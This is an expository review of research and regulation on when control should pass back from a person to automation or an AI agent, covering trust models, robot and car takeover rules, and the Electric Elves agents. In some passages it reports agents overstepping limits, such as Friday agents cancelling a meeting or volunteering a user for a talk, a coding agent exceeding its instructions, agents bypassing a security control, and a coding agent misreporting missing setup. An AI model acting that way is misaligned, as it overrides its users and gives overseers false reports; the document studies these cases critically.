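Lee predicted the use of automatic control with a time-series model. In simplified form, such a model is

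A_t = φ·A_{t−1} + β·(T_t − C_t) + b + e_t

where A_t is the share of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control, T_t is trust, C_t is self-confidence, b is the operator's personal leaning towards automatic or manual control, and e_t is unexplained variation. Lee's models accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. That is a high figure, but a model that includes the previous trial would predict well even if trust mattered little, because people tend to repeat themselves. The percentages describe trust, self-confidence, habit and personal leaning together.

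Later experiments mostly support this comparison of trust with self-confidence. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people doing a warehouse task used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second task, people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. A third experiment found that use also depended on how heavy people felt their workload was.

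In the most detailed recent test, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each saw 30 questions on grammar, travel planning and pictures, and chose whether to answer each one themselves or let a scripted AI assistant answer it. When the analysis included both ratings, a 10-point rise in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14% (calculated from the paper's coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54). Given their margins of error, the two coefficients are close enough to equal and opposite to fit the idea that only the difference between trust and self-confidence matters.

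Trust ratings are still a poor substitute for observing what people do. Patton reviewed studies that measured both trust and the use of automation, and concluded that the two are not strongly correlated. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants reported high trust in 217 of 392 trials but chose full delegation in only 45 of those. In the other 172, they rejected the AI's help or chose to verify its work. This shows that people can trust a system and still reject its help or check what it does. It doesn't measure how often people kept control, because the 172 trials include those in which participants let the AI do the work and then checked it.

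People have no fixed preference for manual or automatic control. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021; not the Lee mentioned earlier) repeated a 1996 pasteuriser experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray, this time with undergraduates. Unlike the original participants, the new ones used automatic control more than manual control.

### Inertia

Inertia, represented by φ in the formula above, is the tendency to stay in the current mode after the reasons for choosing it have changed. Suppose φ is 0.8 and an operator who distrusts a faulty controller uses it 20% of the time. An engineer then repairs the controller, and the operator's trust immediately rises to a level that would eventually lead to 80% use. Each trial closes only a fifth of the remaining gap, so use rises to 32%, 42% and then 49% over the first three trials, about halfway from 20% to 80%.

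Trust may also recover slowly. In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. An operator can therefore take time to regain trust, and then more time to hand back control.

Some inertia is sensible, because switching takes time and effort. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a person who keeps control unless the benefit of handing it back outweighs the burden of switching. If switching takes a minute in either direction, a person should switch only when doing so would save more than a minute, whether they are working by hand or watching the agent. Two people with the same agent and the same opinion of it can therefore make opposite choices because one of them has already taken over.

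A person who works alone also learns nothing new about the agent. *The Confidence Game* (2026) includes this in a mathematical model of delegation, where a user sees how well the agent did only after delegating to it. If a user takes over because of a rare mistake and finishes the task by hand, the agent gets no chance to do the next step correctly. The user's low opinion may then persist because the user sees nothing that would change it.

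Interfaces can strengthen this effect. In the browser extension, users stay in control unless they press "resume", so some may keep control only because it is the default.

### The memory of a failure

After an agent fails, people may lose more trust in it than they should. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to let their pay depend on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. Biswas and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of trust beyond what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, would suggest.

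A sharp fall in trust is not enough to show an overreaction, however. The formula that Biswas and colleagues use as their benchmark is

change in belief = (f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief before the answer, n measures how firmly the person held their initial belief, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. Take a user who thinks an agent is 80% reliable, with n = 5. A first answer that is correct raises the belief by 3 points, to 83%. A first answer that is wrong lowers it by 13 points, to 67%, and it takes four correct answers in a row to return to 80%. Even a perfectly rational user of a fairly good agent should react four times as strongly to an error as to a success.

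Actual participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes, so the error in the example would lower the belief to about 73%. Participants may still have overreacted to errors, as algorithm aversion predicts. The analysis estimated a single rate for correct and wrong answers together, so an underreaction to successes could have hidden an overreaction to errors. Participants also saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves. A user who finishes a web task by hand doesn't see what the agent would have done, and so has fewer chances to correct a bad impression of it.

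Impressions also carry over between tasks. Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. If an agent fails to book a flight, the user may therefore hand less work back to it during a later task, such as filling in a form.

Research has found that people can be averse to algorithms. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that there is also evidence of "algorithm appreciation", and argues that people's willingness to use a system therefore needs scrutiny.

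### Robots that fail early or late

When a failure happens may matter, as well as whether it happens. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people guide a real robot through a slalom course. Participants could leave the robot in full autonomy or switch to a mode in which they shared control. The workload was high and included a second task, so they needed the autonomy to finish on time. The robot's reliability dropped near the beginning, in the middle or late in the run, and an audio message announced each wrong turn.

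The drops affected people's trust, how often they switched modes and when. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed the data and counted 125 switches with the early drop, 181 with the middle drop and 94 with the late one. Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning, so people seem to have reacted mainly to what they saw the robot do, or to how difficult the course was at that point.

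Kaniarasu and colleagues found that, after a warning, people took longest to make the switches labelled "Auto" in the early-drop condition. They interpret this as slowness to recognise an early fault. But "Auto" could refer to the mode people switched to, which would mean they were slow to return control after an early failure. This reading fits better with the paper's finding that people took twice as long to leave autonomy after a middle drop as after an early one. If it is correct, people took control quickly after an early failure but were slow to give it back. The result rests on at most 39 switches, so the effect is not established and should be tested in a new experiment.

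In the same data, participants who received more warnings before switching trusted the robot less but spent more time in full autonomy, which contradicts the simple trust explanation. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. The pattern may also arise because people who stay in autonomy longer experience more of its errors and so hear more warnings before switching.

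In a follow-up experiment in 2013, some operators received feedback while they drove. Yanco, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that the feedback didn't affect trust but improved how control was divided between person and robot. It also led to more mode switches and a higher workload. People can therefore change how they use a robot without changing how much they trust it.

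### After an error by a language-model agent

Evidence about what people do after current agents fail comes mainly from self-reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of 23 kinds of failure and collected 365 ratings. People who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it.

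This result looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, and it is some evidence that experiencing a failure does not generally put regular users off agents for good. However, the study recruited people who use agents often, so anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. Participants also rated what they would do, and the study did not observe what they actually did.

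Bypassing a security control reduced willingness to delegate more than other failures did, with an average rating of 2.14 out of 5. The task may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines how 20 people new to delegating to agents adjust their trust based on a task's privacy, stakes and reversibility. A user might, for example, let an agent continue searching for flights after an error but keep control of the payment.

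In the study by Mittal and colleagues, one participant discarded all of a coding agent's changes and redid the fix by hand after the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The participant still called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A single measure of trust is inadequate here, because an action log would accurately show that the participant kept control in that task, while a questionnaire would accurately show a user willing to delegate again.

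### When finishing is quicker than handing back

A person with no grudge against an agent may still keep control to save time. Finishing by hand is quicker when

F < B + V + p·R

where F is the time to finish the work oneself, B the time to brief the agent on what has changed, V the time to watch it and check the result, p the probability that the result needs repair, and R the time the repair takes. Suppose a programmer has stopped a coding agent, corrected a function by hand and now has to update the tests for it.

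| Minutes of the programmer's time | 3 tests left | 20 tests left |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing by hand | 6 | 40 |
| Briefing the agent | 2 | 2 |
| Checking its work | 3 | 10 |
| Expected repair | 25% × 8 = 2 | 25% × 20 = 5 |
| Total if the agent finishes | 7 | 17 |

A programmer with three tests left saves a minute by keeping control, while one with twenty left saves 23 minutes by handing it back, even though the agent and the programmer's opinion of it are the same in both cases. With three tests left, handing back control would save time only if the chance of a repair were below 12.5%.

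Briefing the agent takes about the same time however much work is left, so it takes longest relative to the remaining work near the end of a task. This could explain why Guo and colleagues' Takeover group, who stepped in late, also tended to keep control.

Times from the same browser recordings make this explanation more plausible. On the standard tasks, an agent step took about 13 seconds and a human step about 15. With two steps left, watching the agent finish would take about 26 seconds, and finishing by hand about 30. One wrong click by the agent would cancel that saving. The comparison may even overstate the agent's advantage, because people often stepped in for awkward things such as captchas, and ordinary steps may have taken them less than 15 seconds. If the user can do something else while the agent works, only the time spent watching counts.

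The agent also has more chances to go wrong when more work remains. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) cites an accuracy of 30% on ten-step tasks for agents of that time. If every step were equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 89% of the time, and the chance of at least one error would be 21% over two steps and 70% over ten. Current agents are much more reliable, but a long remaining task can be a reason to keep control if the agent is weak.

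Previous failures also affect the decision, because they lead people to check more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it. After the first error, a supervisor might check only the agent's actions, but after the second they would have to check its reports too. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who complained that supervising an agent closely took several times longer than doing the job alone.

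Ordinary recordings make it hard to tell whether people keep control because they distrust the agent or because handing control back takes too much time. The two are linked, since someone who distrusts the agent expects more repairs and spends longer checking, which makes a handback less worthwhile. A researcher could separate them by changing only the briefing time, for example by having the agent read the user's edits automatically in half of the tasks. If more people then returned control to an equally reliable agent, time must have been part of the reason they had kept it.

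### Wanting to do it oneself

Some people keep control of a step because they want to do it themselves. This may be true of some users who interrupted Anthropic's coding agent to take the next step, though others may have wanted to learn from doing it or been faster than the agent.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, treats the fulfilment of doing something oneself as a separate concern from trust in the agent. It also cites evidence that people who publish text ghostwritten by AI feel less ownership of it. A writer could expect an agent to write the next paragraph well and still want to write it themselves, in which case a more reliable agent or a faster handback would make little difference to whether they give back control.

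Preference may matter most when neither option saves much time. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students do 16 small tasks in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another could also use an AI assistant, and the third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10 for the group working by hand, but there was no significant difference in time. Some members of the third group still used the assistant rarely or never. They may have preferred working by hand, or they may have acted out of habit or distrust, but the researchers did not ask them why.

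### Trait of the user or response to the situation?

Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation reflects the user more than the task. In their study, differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in how often they wrote to the assistant, while the type of operation had no significant effect. Participants did not avoid the assistant even for deletions.

That conclusion depends on what the experiment varied. All the students who had an assistant used the same one, and their tasks were short and similar, so differences in the situation could explain little of the variation. If half of them had used an assistant that failed on every third request, the assistant's quality might have explained much more of the variation, and differences between students less. The measure also counted messages, so a student who needed three messages to delete a post appeared to rely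 on the assistant more than a student who needed one. Because Dizon and colleagues did not measure a general disposition to trust machines, they treat it as a hypothesis.

Other experiments do find traits that matter. In Lee's third experiment, operators' personal leanings corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Biswas and colleagues found that for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, people's estimate of the AI's accuracy before seeing it work was 8.4 points higher. Experience with a particular agent can then change that estimate, though slowly.

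There is also evidence that how long people keep control depends on the agent. In the CowPilot test, the same three people kept control for longer with the weak model than with the strong one. But these studies don't settle the question. The CowPilot test did not control when people took over. Biswas and colleagues gave everyone an AI whose accuracy depended on the topic, with 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, so differences in delegation between topics could come from the AI's record or from the topics themselves.

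### An experiment that would separate them

The same users would have to work with agents of randomly assigned quality and take over at randomly assigned points. In one possible design, 40 people each do 24 web tasks of 18 steps. A reliable agent works on half of the tasks and an unreliable one on the other half. The agents have neutral names, and participants try both first so that they know what to expect. The computer chooses whether the agent stops at step 3 or step 15, where it reaches something only a person can do, such as a captcha. The participant does that step and then either presses "resume" or carries on by hand.

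The takeover point must be random because people who like to finish tasks may also choose to step in late. Researchers could not then tell whether they kept control because of that preference or because little work remained. In this experiment, everyone faces the same page with the same number of steps left.

A suitable statistical model for the chance that person i hands back control is

logit(P) = a + u_i + (β + v_i)·Q + γ·W

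where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, Q is the agent's quality and W the amount of work remaining. The term u_i shows how far a person's general willingness to return control differs from the average, and v_i how far their reaction to quality does. If keeping control is mainly a trait, u_i will vary widely while β and γ stay near zero. If it is mainly a response, most people will return control more often to the better agent or when more work remains. Both can be true at once. One participant might hand back control in 90% of tasks with the good agent and 50% with the poor one, and another in 60% and 20%. They differ by 30 points with either agent, but both respond to its quality by 40.

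The participants should return a few weeks later and do new tasks, because a difference that lasts only one session could come from mood or an unlucky first impression. In a random half of the tasks, the agent could make a visible mistake shortly before the takeover. If its overall success rate is kept the same, a lower handback rate in those tasks would be due to the recent mistake rather than to the agent being poor overall.

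To test whether people keep control because they prefer to do the work themselves, researchers could guarantee on a few tasks that the agent will complete the remaining steps correctly without being briefed or checked. Anyone who believes the guarantee and still keeps control probably wants to do the work.

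## Who or what should decide when control goes back?

The person who took over should usually decide when to give control back, because they know best why they stepped in and whether the reason has passed. Automatic return works better for corrections that last a few seconds, when pressing a button would take as much effort as the correction. Engineers have also built systems that calculate when to return control or learn it from examples. These can time a return well, but most are built on the assumption that the person agrees to it.

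### A deliberate act by the person

A "resume" button shows exactly when control changed hands and that the person wanted it to. It also lets people act on information that isn't available from sensors or the web page. Suppose a user stops a booking agent because a colleague has phoned to say the meeting may move. The page hasn't changed, so a rule based on the page would let the agent carry on and buy the ticket.

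The main weakness of a button is that people forget to press it or put it off, like the truck drivers who leave their automatic braking switched off. A prompt helps, since drivers in the experiments usually responded to one within seconds. An agent can therefore signal that it is ready and leave the decision to the person, as long as it does so sparingly. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that repeated approval requests can burden users.

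People may also press the button when the automation is not fit to continue. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) addresses this for cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without further input from the driver. The driver must act deliberately to turn the system on, but this action is in effect a request, which the car checks before it starts to drive. For the system to activate, the driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over again. The system must also have passed its self-check, its data recorder must be working, and the road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. If the system is unavailable, the car must show this to the driver.

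Under the same regulation, control returns to the system after a steering takeover only if the driver deliberately hands it back, however short the takeover was. Overriding the system by steering switches it off, and no other function that continuously steers or controls speed may start in its place. If the driver ignored a request to take over and the car had to bring itself to a stop, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

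Such strictness makes sense when drivers may stop watching the road, because if a driver wrongly believes that the car is steering, nobody is steering it. Requiring a deliberate action and a clear signal makes this mistake less likely but slows the return of control. The regulation may soon apply to fewer cars, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an exemption for lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

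A web agent could use checked requests too, for example by keeping its "resume" button inactive while the page is loading or after the site has logged the user out.

### Timers and conditions

After a temporary intervention in Herrmann's scheme, control returns automatically, so users cannot forget to switch the automation back on or wrongly assume that they have. Automatic return also takes no effort, which matters for short takeovers. Pressing a button after each of the brief steering corrections that LeBlanc and colleagues recorded would have added a second task to every lane change.

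A timer has to be set without knowing how long the person will need. An agent that resumes after 60 seconds without a click would have interrupted the user in the ten-step browser example, who needed 90 seconds to compare two products. A two-minute limit would avoid this, but the agent would then wait two minutes after a captcha that took the user five seconds. A visible countdown that any click or keystroke cancels would reduce both problems.

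A condition can follow the situation more closely, for example by returning control once the driver stops steering. Car makers disagree about whether this is wise. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports how four systems respond when a driver steers gently from one side of the lane to the other. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by car insurers.)

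| System | While the driver steers | How lane centring returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on and lets the driver choose the position in the lane | No return needed |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, once the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering, sometimes after a lag |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver switches it on again |

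Ford and Nissan avoid the question by having the driver and the car share the steering. General Motors gives control back to the car when a condition is met, while Tesla requires a deliberate act by the driver. The usual argument for switching the support off is that it prevents mode confusion, because a driver who thinks the support is off may be startled when the car starts steering.

In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) tested whether owners understand these differences. They showed 1,260 regular users a video of the manoeuvre and asked how their own car would respond. For every brand, most owners thought their system would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely. Most Tesla owners therefore made the more dangerous mistake of expecting steering help that the car would no longer give.

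The survey does not show whether these owners notice the change on the road, where they can see the display and feel the wheel. But it is a reason for caution about any automatic return of control, because even regular users can misunderstand what their car does after a takeover. Herrmann's scheme depends on users clearly seeing whether the automation has resumed.

Mueller and colleagues also asked owners what they would do when overtaking a pickup with a trailer. If the pickup had been weaving, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. If it drove steadily close to their lane, they were 40% less likely. There was no clear difference on an empty road.

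Few owners in any group said they would keep their hands off the wheel. In the weaving scenario, the shares were 7% for Ford and 11% for General Motors, which both allow hands-free driving, and 3% for Nissan and 9% for Tesla, which both require hands on the wheel. With about 315 owners per brand, that is only about 13 more General Motors owners than Ford owners, and 19 more Tesla owners than Nissan owners. What owners say they would do may also differ from what they actually do.

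In IIHS's summary, Mueller suggests that drivers may avoid steering because repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance. This would support Herrmann's argument that people step in less when returning control is awkward. However, most owners of the systems that switch off believed theirs stayed on, so few can have been consciously avoiding the nuisance. They may have learned the habit without noticing why, or people who choose a Tesla or a Cadillac may differ from those who choose a Nissan.

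### What the takeover reveals about the return

In all four systems in the survey, the automation resumes when a driver who has been accelerating releases the pedal. Braking switches the automation off until the driver reactivates it.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a similar distinction for assistance systems that the driver has to supervise at all times. In the original text, speed control must resume after the driver has overridden it by accelerating, but after the driver has braked harder than the system, it must not resume without a separate action. The steering rules are less strict than those in Regulation No. 157, since the system may stay active during an override if the driver's input has priority.

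The distinction makes sense because the pedal roughly indicates why the driver stepped in. Someone who accelerates usually wants more speed for a moment, while someone who brakes may have seen a danger that the car missed. A web agent could use the type of takeover in the same way. It could continue by itself after the user solves a captcha, but it should wait for "resume" after the user stops a payment.

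The condition can also include the person's state. Under IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1*, cruise control that has stopped the car in traffic should not drive off again by itself if the driver is looking away or the car has been standing for too long. The car can still drive off by itself in ordinary queues, and it needs the driver's help only when the driver may have lost track of the traffic.

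### Calculating when to stop waiting

Another approach is to compare the value of waiting for a person with the harm caused by delay. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) develops this approach for Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and offer its user as a speaker.

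Friday often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user knew more about this than Friday did, but did not always reply when asked. The first version learned when to ask, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, but this led to new failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

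Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. Each step either gives the decision to a person or an agent, or changes the arrangements with other people, for example by postponing the meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to answer before the agent decides. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected value.

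Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 6. Answers arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a minute, and waiting t minutes costs 0.02t². If the agent takes the decision back after T minutes, the expected value is

EU(T) = ∫ 0.1·e^(−0.1t) · (10 − 0.02t²) dt + e^(−0.1T) · (6 − 0.02T²), for t from 0 to T

The integral covers cases where the person answers in time. The last term covers cases where they do not, which have probability e^(−0.1T).

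| Agent takes the decision back after | Expected value | Agent decides in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 6.00 | 100% of cases |
| 5 minutes | 7.21 | 61% |
| 10 minutes | 7.47 | 37% |
| 20 minutes | 7.08 | 14% |
| Never | 6.00 | 0% |

The best time to wait is 10 minutes. Each extra minute brings about a 10% chance of a decision that is 4 points better, an expected gain of 0.4 points. It also loses about 0.04T points, where T is the number of minutes already waited, so the loss is small at first and equals the gain at 10 minutes. Asking and then waiting forever is no better than never asking.

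With r for the rate of answers, q_H and q_A for the value of the two decisions, and c for the cost factor, the best time is

T = r · (q_H − q_A) / (2c)

If the agent improves and its decision is worth 8, it should take the decision back after 5 minutes. If the person answers twice as fast, the agent should wait twice as long, up to 20 minutes, because a fast responder is worth waiting for. Only about 2% of cases would last that long.

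### How the result depends on the model

Whether there is a best waiting time depends on how the harm from delay grows. If every minute of delay lost the same 0.3 points, waiting another minute would always be worthwhile, and the agent should never take the decision back. If every minute lost 0.5 points, the agent should never ask. A time limit helps when each minute of delay does more harm than the last, as when more people arrive in the meeting room, or when an answer becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts.

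The second reason is common in practice. Suppose the person is away half the time, never answers while away, and otherwise answers at a rate of 0.2 a minute. The average rate is 0.1 a minute at the start, as before. After five minutes of silence, the chance that the person is there has fallen from 50% to 27%, and the average rate to about 0.05 a minute. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should take the decision back after about 5 minutes instead of 10. An agent that can see whether the person is online could choose a better time than either.

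If Friday can postpone the meeting after 10 minutes and so reset the penalty for waiting to zero, the situation is again worth 7.47, as it was at the start. Deciding at once is worth 6, so postponing is better if it inconveniences the others by less than 1.47 points. Ten minutes later the same comparison gives the same result, and Friday postpones again. This is how an agent can delay a meeting 50 times while each delay looks reasonable. To prevent it, the model has to apply a larger penalty to each further postponement, or the agent has to plan one longer delay from the start.

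The working system used a Markov decision process (a standard method for planning under uncertainty) to choose strategies. Scerri and colleagues report that it made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions. They both built and used the system, so their assessment is not independent.

### Silence as consent

The calculation treats silence as permission. In the example, the agent acts without an answer in 37% of cases. The formula does not distinguish between people who missed the message, people who are still thinking, and people who chose not to answer because they disagree. It also adds up the benefit to the whole team, so an agent can serve the team by giving its own user a task the user does not want.

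The problem becomes more serious if an agent uses the same rule during a manual interval. A user who has taken over the browser and is reading quietly is keeping control on purpose, not failing to answer a question, so an agent that took control back would be overruling them.

Subtracting a penalty for acting without permission would only move the deadline. A penalty of 3 points would lower the value of the agent's decision to 3, and the agent would still act without permission after waiting 17.5 minutes. Only a firm rule against acting without permission guarantees consent, and in the example, waiting for ever yields 1.47 points less on average than the best deadline.

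Users of Electric Elves wanted such rules, for example to ensure that certain decisions always came to them. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions, whatever the result of the calculation. Mirsky and colleagues propose transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents and likewise hold that an agent should respect its user's chosen limits, even if it could gain more autonomy. The models for these strategies would have to cover permissions, whether an action can be undone, and whether the person is available. An agent might then reclaim a decision about sorting search results after a minute but wait indefinitely before paying for something.

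### When both sides can take control

Some robots can take control back while the operator is still steering. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022), 13 people guided a simulated robot through a disaster site, and either the operator or the robot could switch between remote control and autonomy.

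The older of two controllers compared the robot's actual movement with the movement an automatic planner would have chosen. If the gap was large, it switched control between the person and the robot. When a person slows down to look at something, this rule treats the slowdown as bad driving and gives the robot control. The person then takes control back, and the two may repeat this several times.

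The newer controller applied a ranked list of hand-written rules before making this comparison. It used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was looking at the screen, and the robot's path to estimate whether they were exploring a place of interest. An attentive operator who was exploring kept control. If the operator looked away while steering a moving robot, the robot took over.

| Average per run | Older controller | Newer controller |
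|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over control, counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Switches started by the robot | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

With the older controller, control changed hands about every ten seconds. The newer one roughly halved the conflicts and led to fewer collisions, but completion time and reported workload did not change significantly. Each person tried both controllers, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. But the study had 13 participants and one simulated site, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

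This controller returns control to the robot when the operator looks away, whereas under the IIHS protocol cruise control should not resume when the driver looks away. Both rules can be right, because the robot can navigate unsupervised for a while, which is safer than relying on an inattentive operator, but the car needs a driver who watches the road and should stay still without one. Designers of an automatic return therefore need to know whether the agent will need supervision afterwards.

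The older controller assumed that operators were willing to give up control, and the frequent conflicts suggest that they often were not. Panagopoulos and colleagues cite another solution, from manufacturing, in which control changes hands only if one side proposes it and the other agrees. This would prevent these conflicts, but in an emergency it could leave control with someone who is not paying attention.

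### Switches that learn from corrections

Robot training has produced the most detailed rules for switching control in both directions. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy a person's actions, but its small mistakes lead it into situations the person never demonstrated. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the robot acts and an expert says what the right action would have been in the situations it reached. The expert has to do this without full control of the robot, which is unsafe and awkward for a human.

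In HG-DAgger, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019), a human expert makes both decisions, taking over when the robot seems to be entering an unsafe situation and handing control back once it is safe again. The robot then trains on the actions recorded during these takeovers. In simulated and real driving, it did better than when trained with DAgger or simple imitation. The expert can judge safety without a formula but has to watch the robot all the time.

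With LazyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), the person does not have to keep watch. The robot predicts how far its next action would differ from the person's and asks for help if the predicted difference exceeds an upper threshold. While the person is in control, the robot keeps computing the action it would have taken. It takes control back when the actual difference between that action and the person's falls below a second, lower threshold.

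The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. Take six steps with the following disagreement scores, starting with the robot in control:

| Step | Disagreement | One threshold at 0.5 | Takeover above 0.5, return below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Robot | Robot |
| 2 | 0.55 | Person | Person |
| 3 | 0.45 | Robot | Person |
| 4 | 0.52 | Person | Person |
| 5 | 0.40 | Robot | Person |
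| 6 | 0.15 | Robot | Robot |
| Switches | | 4 | 2 |
| Steps by the person | | 2 | 4 |

If the score wavers around a single threshold of 0.5, control passes back and forth. Adding a lower threshold for returning control keeps the person in control until the disagreement has clearly passed. This avoids two switches but requires two extra steps from the person, so it is worthwhile if a switch is more trouble than a step. Returning control below 0.42 would also give two switches, with only three steps by the person. The gap between the thresholds needs to be just wide enough to prevent switches caused by wavering. If it is too wide, a score that settles at 0.25 will leave the person in control indefinitely, even though the robot could continue.

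In simulations, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often on average than SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single threshold, and the robots performed about as well. It also cut switches by 60% on a real robot that handled fabric. In cars, a gap between thresholds is one way to meet the requirement in UN Regulation No 171 that manufacturers prevent rapid changes between standby and active operation.

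### Agreement is not the same as readiness

A robot can have a low disagreement score and still fail after it takes control back. It may agree with every movement while a person moves its arm through empty space, then fail at the same difficult grasp as before. ThriftyDAgger, a second method from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), therefore also estimates the risk that the robot will fail at the task. The robot calls the person if the situation is unfamiliar or the risk is high, and takes control back only if the disagreement and the risk are both low.

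The method also sets its thresholds to match how often the person is willing to help. In one study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a concentration game. With this method, the robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better in the game. Good timing can save a busy supervisor a lot of work, at least when the robots' tasks are known in advance.

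Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) later trained a switch to imitate people's decisions to intervene, and it asks for help less often as the robot's actions come closer to theirs. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let a person gently push a robot arm while it continues to work. This is shared control, like the Ford and Nissan steering, so no one has to decide when to hand control back. In the 2026 robot-team model mentioned earlier, the burden of switching also creates a gap between the point of takeover and the point of return, without anyone having to set two thresholds.

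People who train robots have agreed to help and expect control to change hands, but users who take over from a web agent have not agreed to this. In web agents, a learned switch would therefore be better used to suggest handing control back than to do it automatically. The agent could silently predict the user's next step as they work, and offer to continue after three correct predictions in a row. This would need a new predictor, because the existing one for browser agents predicts only takeovers.

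### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The article sets no rules for who may restart the system, under what conditions, or how people should learn that it has resumed.

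A system could therefore have an excellent stop button and still resume by itself a minute later. Arguably, this would defeat the purpose of the article, since people have hardly stopped a system that soon carries on without them. But a court or regulator would have to infer this from the general duty of oversight. The article also would not apply to most shopping and coding assistants, because they fall outside the high-risk category.

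Feng and colleagues propose regulating the interfaces of agents directly, much as existing laws require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They suggest six features to regulate, including controls for pausing an agent and taking over from it. They note that regulators would have to consider what happens to actions already in progress, and how to design a safe rollback and follow-up after a takeover. They do not propose a rule for when the agent may resume.

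Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start where companies have the least reason to act voluntarily, such as providing information about whether an agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) is still secure. Takeover controls would probably come later, because they make a product more useful and companies therefore have a reason to offer them. However, a company that earns money from its agent's work benefits when the agent gets the task back quickly, and could encourage this with a large "resume" button, repeated prompts or a short timer. Feng and colleagues want regulators to learn from the rules against "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices that benefit the company, and these return controls would be a natural place to apply that lesson.

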